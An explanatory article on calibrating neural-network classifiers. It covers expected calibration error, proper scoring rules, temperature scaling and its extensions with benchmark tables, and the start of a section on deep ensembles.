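# Deep ensembles and temperature scaling as baselines for uncertainty and calibration in neural networks

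## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the predicted events happen. When a calibrated weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Deep ensembles and temperature scaling are two simple methods for making a neural network's probabilities more trustworthy. Both became standard after papers published in 2017, and researchers usually compare more elaborate methods with one or the other.

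Calibration matters whenever someone acts on a model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network is unsure, and a diagnostic system should pass a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. Neither safeguard works if the network reports 99% confidence in the cases it gets wrong.

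### From logits to a confidence

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of $K$ classes. The last layer of the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "horse" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts "cat". Its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts, which here is 0.66.

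Nothing in this arithmetic makes 0.66 the right number. Softmax guarantees positive outputs that sum to one, and that is all it guarantees. For the outputs to deserve the name of probabilities they have to match observed frequencies: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Writing $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, the condition is

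$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model that gets 65 of those 100 right is overconfident, and one that gets 90 right is underconfident. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

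### The top class and the whole vector

The condition above concerns only the class that the model ranks first. A stricter condition requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right. For example, among all inputs that receive the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three classes should occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The two conditions are equivalent when there are two classes, but with more classes a model can meet the first and fail the second. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two driving systems that process the same image. Both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other assigns it to "animal". A test of the top class treats these outputs as identical, although a car should perhaps respond to them differently.

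A condition of intermediate strength checks each class separately. For example, whenever the model gives class $k$ a probability of 0.1, class $k$ should occur a tenth of the time. A model can meet this condition and still be miscalibrated on the whole probability vector. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class example in which the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) when the model outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and (0, 0.7, 0.3) when it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which is equally common. Class one receives 0.1 both times and occurs 10% of the time on average, so the model passes the check for that class even though 0.1 is wrong in both cases. Their full example satisfies top-class calibration and calibration for every class, but not calibration of the whole vector. Most experiments nonetheless report top-class calibration, in part because the number of possible vectors grows so fast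 with the number of classes that no ordinary test set can cover them.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

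This made-up example has ten predictions on a two-class problem, where confidence cannot be below 0.5. An asterisk marks a wrong prediction.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60*, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.625 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90*, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95* | 0.90 | 4/6 ≈ 0.667 | 0.233 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.19. With the same ten predictions in a single bin, average confidence is 0.79, accuracy is 0.70, and the ECE drops to 0.09, because underconfidence in the lower bin partly cancels overconfidence in the upper bin. Splitting each of the two original bins in half instead raises the ECE to 0.29.

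The swings are smaller with thousands of predictions, but they do not vanish. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, averaging within bins can hide calibration error but never add to it. The paper also measures the error that remained after recalibrating a classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

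Fine bins, by contrast, overestimate calibration error when data are scarce. Suppose every prediction from a perfectly calibrated model has its own bin. A prediction with confidence 0.8 has a 0.8 probability of being right, with a gap of 0.2, and a 0.2 probability of being wrong, with a gap of 0.8. The average gap is 0.32, even though the true error is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias of binned ECE is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions give better estimates than bins of equal width. Small differences in ECE between two nearly calibrated methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

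The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) ranked ten models per dataset under many variants of the measure and checked how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Average agreement was about 0.4 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and about 0.1 to 0.35 on a set of handwritten digits. In one of their ImageNet results, a correction method that itself uses binning cut the ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for ECE, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major measures.

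Even if we could measure calibration exactly, a perfectly calibrated model could still be useless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its outputs don't distinguish dogs from cats.

### Proper scoring rules

Scores that reward useful probabilities are older than neural networks. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way of grading forecasters that would not tempt them into "playing the system". His answer, now the Brier score, is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

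$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability given to class $k$ in case $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Brier's own illustration has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, and they score 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to give a 30% chance of rain every time, and would score 0.42.

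The other common score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log loss, which looks only at the probability given to the class that occurred:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i}(y_i)$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does, because it grows without limit as the probability given to the true class approaches zero. Some researchers therefore prefer the Brier score for ranking methods.

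Both are strictly proper scoring rules. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a forecaster who believes in a distribution $Q$ gets the best expected score by reporting $Q$ and does worse by reporting anything else. For an event with a true probability of 0.7 this takes one line to check. With two classes it is enough to score a single probability $p$, which halves Brier's original figure, and the expected score is

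$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = (p-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. An innocent-looking alternative, the absolute error $|p-y|$, has an expected value of $0.7 - 0.4p$. It is smallest at $p = 1$, so it rewards exaggeration.

Networks usually train on NLL but can still end up miscalibrated, because the guarantee holds for the true distribution and a network trains on only a finite sample from it. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training NLL by becoming more confident. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL rose.

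### Calibration and refinement

The line of algebra above already has the shape of a general result. The term $(p-0.7)^2$ is the price of reporting the wrong number, and 0.21 is what remains even with the right one. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits in this way, for any finite number of classes. Let $S$ be the model's probability for an event and $C$ the actual frequency of the event among all cases that receive that value of $S$. For the two-class Brier score,

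$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is zero when the model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The refinement term is small when the model sorts cases into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to those groups.

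*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses a population with two equally common types of case, where the event happens 90% of the time in one type and 10% in the other. The first row below is the paper's example, and the other two extend it.

| Model's probabilities for the two types | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
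| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The overconfident model in the last row has the worst ECE, but its Brier score is far better than the constant model's. Replacing its 0.99 predictions with 0.9 and its 0.01 predictions with 0.1 would correct the overconfidence. No such replacement helps the constant model, because it gives both types the same prediction, which adds 0.16 to its Brier score. In general, post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a finished model's outputs without changing the model itself, can lower the calibration term but never the refinement term. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of post-hoc calibration methods, therefore ranks them by how much they improve the Brier score and keeps ECE as a diagnostic.

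The Brier score is a proper score, but a low value can come from good calibration or good refinement, and the total alone does not show which. Two proper scores can also rank the same models differently. A comparison of methods is easiest to trust when it reports accuracy, a proper score and a direct measure of calibration.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even the best model in the table scores 0.09, because the information it has about each case does not determine the outcome. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself, is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model and the features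 it receives. For example, a new blood test can make a seemingly random outcome predictable. The distinction is still useful, because a confidence of 0.5 may mean that a photograph is too blurred for anyone to read or that the network's training data included few animals of that sort, and the number alone does not distinguish the two.

Epistemic uncertainty matters most under dataset shift, when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. A model can be calibrated on one source of data and not on another. A classifier that is right on 80% of its 0.8-confidence predictions for one hospital's scans may be right on only 60% of them when the scans come from a different machine, and its confidences would not reveal the drop. The methods that Guo and colleagues tested all assume that the test data are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training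 and held-out data, rather than out-of-distribution.

Probability theory offers a textbook treatment of epistemic uncertainty, the Bayesian neural network. Ordinary training settles on one value for the network's weights $w$. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$, updates it on the training data $D$ to get a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, and averages the predictions of all possible networks according to their posterior probability:

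$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

When the data leave many different networks plausible and those networks disagree about an input, the average is spread out and the confidence is low. This average is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the network's weights, and a modern network has millions or more. The posterior has no formula that can be integrated by hand, and it is too irregular and has too many dimensions to cover with a grid of points. Exact inference is feasible only for the simplest networks, so every practical method is an approximation.

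Neither baseline computes this integral. Temperature scaling divides all the logits of a trained network by one positive number, chosen to fit held-out data. This corrects the network's confidence but cannot change its refinement. A deep ensemble trains several networks of the same design on the same data from different random starts and averages their predictions. This changes the predictions themselves, so it can improve refinement as well, and disagreement among the networks gives some indication of where the training data don't determine the answer.

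## How does temperature scaling work, and do more elaborate methods beat it?

Temperature scaling divides every logit of a trained network by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Values above 1 move them closer together, and values below 1 move them further apart. The table shows four temperatures applied to the logits (4, 1, 0).

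| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

The ratio between the probabilities of two classes is $e^{(z_j - z_k)/T}$, so raising $T$ from 1 to 2 takes the square root of every ratio. Class 1 is about 20 times as probable as class 2 at $T = 1$ and about 4.5 times as probable at $T = 2$. For the same reason, temperature scaling works even on a model that outputs only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by $T$.

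Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, for any single input, a higher temperature makes the classifier's distribution more spread out, as measured by entropy, the usual measure, and by most of the alternatives. Of all the distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is also the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard way to measure how far one distribution is from another.

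### Fitting the temperature

The network trains as usual, with $T = 1$. Its weights then stay fixed while an optimiser minimises the NLL on held-out examples by adjusting the temperature. The training examples are unsuitable because a large network classifies nearly all of them correctly, so the best temperature for them would make the network even more confident. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, fitted the temperature on another 5,000 and tested on 10,000.

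A hypothetical two-class network has a confidence of 0.95 on every held-out example but is right on only 80% of them. The gap between its two logits is $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. A confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$, so the best temperature is $2.94/1.39 \approx 2.12$. This temperature lowers the NLL from 0.64 to 0.50.

Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the NLL on the held-out data always equals the NLL expected if outcomes matched the model's probabilities. In this example, a confidence of 0.95 gives an expected NLL of 0.20, but the NLL on the held-out data is 0.64. At a confidence of 0.80, both are 0.50. Mattei and Loureiro also describe an alternative rule, which picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy and has performed about as well in experiments.

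The best temperature is easy to find because the NLL is convex in $1/T$, so it has no false minima. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. The exception is a held-out set on which the network makes no mistakes. The NLL then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the scaled network's confidence approaches 100%. This is a risk when the network is accurate and the held-out set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a slight penalty to the fit.

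Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea of temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same multiplier to two-class forecasts to test whether they were calibrated. Cox wrote that a multiplier below 1 meant that the "probabilities vary too much". In 1999 John Platt fitted a multiplier and an added constant to the scores of support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier. Temperature scaling is Platt's method without the constant, extended to any number of classes.

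### What the temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature preserves their order, so the class with the largest logit keeps the largest probability. The network's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, are the same at every temperature.

With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. Confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two logits, so a larger gap gives higher confidence at any temperature. Because the ranking stays the same, temperature scaling does not make the network better at telling its mistakes from its correct predictions. A hospital that sends the least confident 10% of its scans to a radiologist would send the same scans before and after scaling. Scaling does help if the hospital uses a fixed threshold, such as referring every scan with a confidence below 0.9, because predictions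 made with 0.9 confidence are then correct about 90% of the time.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the ranking of cases by confidence. At $T = 1$, a case with logits (2.5, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.86 and one with logits (10, 8.5, 0) has 0.82. At $T = 2$ the order reverses, with confidences of 0.64 and 0.68. The first case has two unlikely classes that both gain probability at the higher temperature, while the second has only one other class with a substantial probability. These changes may help or hurt, since the temperature was not chosen to improve the ranking.

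### The experiments of 2017

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling a standard method by documenting overconfidence in neural networks and showing how much of it a single number could correct. They first looked for the causes by varying one feature of a network at a time. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew as they added layers or made them wider. It also grew when they added batch normalization, a technique that rescales signals inside the network to make training easier, even though accuracy improved slightly. ECE fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling well past the point where accuracy was best.

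All four findings fit the previous section's explanation that overconfidence comes from overfitting the training loss. Guo and colleagues did not claim to prove that these features cause overconfidence. Still, the designers of the most accurate image classifiers of the time had been adding layers, using batch normalization, and reducing weight decay.

The researchers then compared temperature scaling with several older or more flexible corrections. Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the positions and heights of the steps from the data. Bayesian binning into quantiles averages over many ways of drawing the bins. All three methods treat a problem with many classes as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each class, and then rescale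 the resulting probabilities to sum to one.

Vector scaling and matrix scaling generalize temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and added constant. Matrix scaling replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full $K \times K$ matrix, so the logit for "cat" can affect the corrected logit for "dog". Temperature scaling is the special case in which $W$ has $1/T$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $b$ is zero.

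The next table lists ECE in percent for seven of the 19 combinations of dataset and network. Birds and Cars contain photographs in about 200 classes each, and 20 News and Reuters contain news texts. ResNet is a family of image classifiers whose names include the number of layers.

| Dataset and network | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
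|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 |
| 20 News | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
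| Reuters | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the measured calibration error by fitting a single parameter, while matrix scaling increased the error. Matrix scaling fits $K(K+1)$ parameters, or 10,100 for 100 classes, and it had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. *Classifier Calibration (2021)*, a survey, compares matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer to the network, with the same risk of overfitting.

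Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on the image datasets, but in their table histogram binning had a lower ECE on Cars, on a dataset of house numbers, and on CIFAR-10 with the network shown above. Histogram binning also did better on 20 News, a text dataset. On Reuters, another text dataset, the network was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling raised its ECE slightly, and only vector scaling lowered it.

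Most of these exceptions look less serious when the methods are compared by NLL, a proper scoring rule, instead of ECE. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL in all 19 combinations, including Reuters, and always reached a lower NLL than any of the three binning methods. Histogram binning also raised the ResNet-152's error rate on ImageNet from 22% to 48%, because it gave many classes nearly the same probability and no longer reliably ranked the most likely one first. Vector scaling performed about as well as temperature scaling. Its NLL was lower in ten combinations, higher in eight and equal in one, and the differences were usually small.

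### Does one number suffice?

Guo and colleagues concluded from these results that the miscalibration of networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". Their main evidence was that vector scaling, which can fit a different multiplier for each class, produced nearly the same multiplier for all of them. This is good evidence that the classes did not need separate multipliers. But it leaves open whether different predictions need different temperatures, because vector scaling, like temperature scaling, applies the same parameters to every prediction.

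Extending the earlier example shows why this matters. Half of the cases still have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 80%, while the other half have a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 75%. The first half needs a temperature of 2.12, and the second needs no correction, which means a temperature of 1. The single temperature with the lowest NLL across all cases is about 1.79.

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
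|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Second half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Temperature scaling repairs most of the overconfidence in the first group and makes the second group underconfident. The NLL improves from 0.60 to 0.55, but the ECE barely changes, from 0.075 to 0.070. More held-out data would not help, because a single temperature cannot correct both groups.

Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) tested this possibility on real networks in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*. Their method feeds the ten largest logits of each prediction, in descending order, into a tiny neural network with two hidden layers of five units each, which outputs a temperature for that prediction alone. The method still divides all the logits of a prediction by the same positive number, so the predicted class does not change.

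They also tested ensemble temperature scaling, an earlier and simpler extension. Despite its name, it uses a single network. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution, and fits the weights along with the temperature. The table shows some of the ECEs, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | A temperature per prediction |
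|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 12.96 | 3.64 | 2.11 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet5 | 7.54 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 6.39 | 2.17 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 2.98 | 5.91 | 2.94 | 1.43 |

In the last row, ordinary temperature scaling nearly doubled the ECE of a network that was only mildly miscalibrated. On the ImageNet ResNet, it removed two thirds of the error, ensemble temperature scaling removed half of what was left, and the tiny network then gave almost no further improvement. The 2017 claim therefore holds in the sense that temperature scaling provides most of the gain, at least for badly overconfident networks, but the remaining error is often large enough to measure and correct. These results rest mainly on ECE, which is a weaker basis for ranking methods than a proper score.

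Theory points the same way. Suppose a two-class network produces a score $s$, the difference between its logits, and that the two classes are equally common. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other, and the same variance $\sigma^2$ for both, then Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of the first class as

$$\log\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{first class} \mid s)}{\mathbb{P}(\text{second class} \mid s)} = \frac{(s+m)^2 - (s-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2m}{\sigma^2}\,s$$

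The exact correction is to divide $s$ by $T = \sigma^2/2m$, which temperature scaling can do. If one class is more common but these score distributions are unchanged, the correction also needs an added constant. Platt's method can supply this constant, but temperature scaling cannot, because it never changes a probability of 0.5. If the two variances differ, the correction needs a term in $s^2$, which neither method includes.

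In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use a simple setting of this kind to argue for corrections more flexible than a single temperature. For two classes, they propose quadratic scaling, which includes the $s^2$ term. Mattei and Loureiro cite this work as showing that the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases, and they call it an open question why temperature scaling performs as well as it does.

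### Regularised matrix scaling

Matrix scaling failed in 2017 because it had too many parameters to fit, and one remedy is to penalise those that matter least. Dirichlet calibration, introduced in 2019, applies matrix scaling to the log predicted probabilities and penalises large off-diagonal entries of $W$ and large constants in $b$. The penalty keeps the correction close to vector scaling unless departing from it fits the data much better.

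For problems with several classes, the main proposal of Berta and colleagues is structured matrix scaling, which separately penalizes the matrix's diagonal entries, its off-diagonal entries and the constants. It sets the strength of each penalty from the number of classes and the number of held-out examples. The penalties keep the correction close to a simple form when there is little data and relax as the data grows. A reduced version, structured vector scaling, drops the off-diagonal entries.

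The same researchers built CalArena, the 2026 benchmark of post-hoc methods, and it is the largest test of these ideas so far. It contains nearly 2,000 experiments, each of which pairs a dataset with a trained model. Every method fits its correction to the model's held-out predictions and then applies it to the test predictions. The measure is post-hoc improvement, the drop in the Brier score:

$$\Phi = \text{Brier score before correction} - \text{Brier score after correction}$$

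A correction cannot lower the refinement term, so any improvement must come from better calibration. But a correction can raise the refinement term, and $\Phi$ penalizes that increase.

In one case from the benchmark, a version of histogram binning with equal numbers of predictions in each bin lowered average ECE on ImageNet by 2.8 percentage points but cut accuracy by 74 points. The method used ten bins per class, so each bin held about a tenth of the images, although each class makes up only about a thousandth of them. Even if the top bin for "goldfish" contained every goldfish, only about 1% of its images would be goldfish, so no image could get a goldfish probability much above 1%.

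The following table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100, on the four groups of experiments with more than two classes. TabRepo and TabArena both use tabular data, such as customer records. The models are mostly classical in TabRepo and recent neural networks in TabArena.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Images (20 experiments) | TabRepo (520) | TabArena (84) | ImageNet (8) |
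|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 5.17 | 0.63 | 0.02 | too slow |
| Structured vector scaling | $2K$ | 4.80 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 4.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 4.09 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 4.06 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Dirichlet calibration | $K(K+1)$ | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.01 | too slow |
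| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | −10.12 | −0.04 | −0.06 | too slow |

Structured matrix scaling comes first overall. On the image datasets, Berta and colleagues report that it won close to 95% of its comparisons with rival methods on the same experiment. So it reliably does better than temperature scaling on problems with several classes, as long as there are not too many. With 1,000 classes it would have about a million parameters to fit, and ensemble temperature scaling came first instead.

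The advantage is modest. On the image datasets, temperature scaling achieved about four fifths of the improvement of structured matrix scaling. The two were even closer on top-class confidence, where temperature scaling reduced ECE by an average of 8.6 percentage points and structured matrix scaling by 8.9. Much of the benefit of structured matrix scaling comes from the probabilities of the other classes and from a small gain in accuracy, averaging 0.8 percentage points. On TabArena there was hardly any miscalibration to correct, and no method helped much.

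Berta and colleagues conclude that plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration do not improve substantially on temperature scaling. The averages in the table are worse than that suggests, with both methods far behind temperature scaling on the image datasets. Structured matrix scaling, which did best, fits just as many parameters, so its advantage over them comes from its penalty rather than its flexibility. However, the benchmark ran every method with fixed settings, and Dirichlet calibration might do better with its penalties tuned for each dataset.

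Results with two classes are similar. On average, the best methods were Platt's method applied to logits, quadratic scaling, and beta calibration, which also fits three parameters. In the 13 image experiments, Platt's method improved the Brier score by 0.034 and temperature scaling improved it by 0.028. On the older tabular models, no method consistently beat the uncorrected probabilities.

Some caution is warranted because the team that built CalArena also invented the method that won its multiclass comparison. The team has published the predictions and code, so others can check the result. CalArena has few image experiments and no tests of language models, which a later section covers. It also uses ordinary held-out and test sets, so it cannot show which correction still works when the data shift, a setting where temperature scaling often does badly.

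### The price of flexibility

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form $Wz + b$ that never changes the predicted class. If the largest entry of $Wz + b$ is in the same position as the largest entry of $z$ for every $z$, then $W$ and $b$ can only multiply all the logits by one positive number and add the same amount to every logit. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, so only the temperature has an effect.

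An example with vector scaling makes the result plausible. If the multipliers for two classes are 1 and 1.2, the logits (5, 4.5) become (5, 5.4), and the prediction switches to the second class. Any difference between the multipliers switches the prediction for some pair of logits. A more flexible method that keeps every prediction has to be nonlinear, like the method of Tomani and colleagues.

Temperature scaling never changes which class a network predicts, but it is debatable how much this matters. Mattei and Loureiro recommend it over matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration for very accurate classifiers, where a changed prediction is more likely to be a new mistake. A hospital that approved a network for its accuracy may also want a correction that leaves every diagnosis unchanged. But structured matrix scaling increases accuracy, so some changes are for the better. If a network systematically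 gives one class too little probability, correcting the probabilities will sometimes show that this class was the best guess.

### Changing the training instead

All the methods so far start from a trained network. Another approach is to prevent overconfidence during training, and two common techniques do this by changing the loss.

Label smoothing changes the training targets. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class, which a network can approach only by making its logits ever larger. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the logits.

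Focal loss changes the penalty. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, it replaces $-\log p$ with

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the user chooses. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p = 0.9$ counts for only a hundredth of its usual loss, so the network gains little by becoming more confident about examples it already classifies well. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey, illustrates the effect on a two-class problem with $\gamma = 5$. Accuracy was almost the same as with the ordinary loss, 83.4% against 83.8%, and calibration was better.

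Focal loss achieves this by giving up a proper scoring rule's guarantee that predicting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. For an event with a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at a prediction of about 0.70. This push toward underconfidence can offset the overconfidence from overfitting, but nothing ensures that the two cancel out.

A fair comparison between an ordinary network and one trained with a method such as focal loss or label smoothing applies the same post-hoc correction to both, then compares them on a proper score. A network trained with focal loss may have a lower ECE simply because its logits are smaller. Temperature scaling could shrink the ordinary network's logits in a fraction of a second, and the advantage would then vanish or could even reverse. Label smoothing sets the same target for a clear photograph and an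 ambiguous one. If this makes the network's outputs for the two more alike, it damages refinement, and no later correction can undo the damage. An overconfident network may still separate the two cases well.

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, which argues that overconfidence is not always harmful. *VOLTA* also reports an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10 for its classifier, also called VOLTA, against 0.027 for temperature scaling, but the difference could come entirely from better features. The classifier uses features from a network already trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, whereas the temperature-scaled network was a small one trained only on CIFAR-10. The classifier also includes temperature scaling as its last step, and the ten methods it is compared with do not include a deep ensemble.

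A second experiment in the paper makes a fairer comparison by using the same features throughout. Ray and Srivastava started from a version of VOLTA with four extra training losses and removed them one at a time. No removal made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, ECE, Brier score or NLL, though with only three training runs per version the test could have missed small effects. The full version had an ECE of 0.024 in this experiment, more than twice the headline figure. Fixing one of its temperatures at 1 lowered the ECE to 0.007, a larger change than removing any of the four losses produced.

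## How do deep ensembles work, and what did the first experiments show?

Researchers had combined the predictions of several neural networks since at least 1990, mostly to improve accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016, published 2017) tested whether a deep ensemble also estimates uncertainty well. They presented the method as a simpler, non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks.

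### The recipe

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. A classifier trained on NLL already meets this condition.
2. Give $M$ networks different random starting weights and train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently for each. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Run a new input through all the networks and average their probabilities with equal weights. If network $m$ gives class $k$ a probability of $p_{mk}$, the ensemble's probability for that class is

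$$\bar p_k = \frac{p_{1k} + p_{2k} + \dots + p_{Mk}}{M}$$

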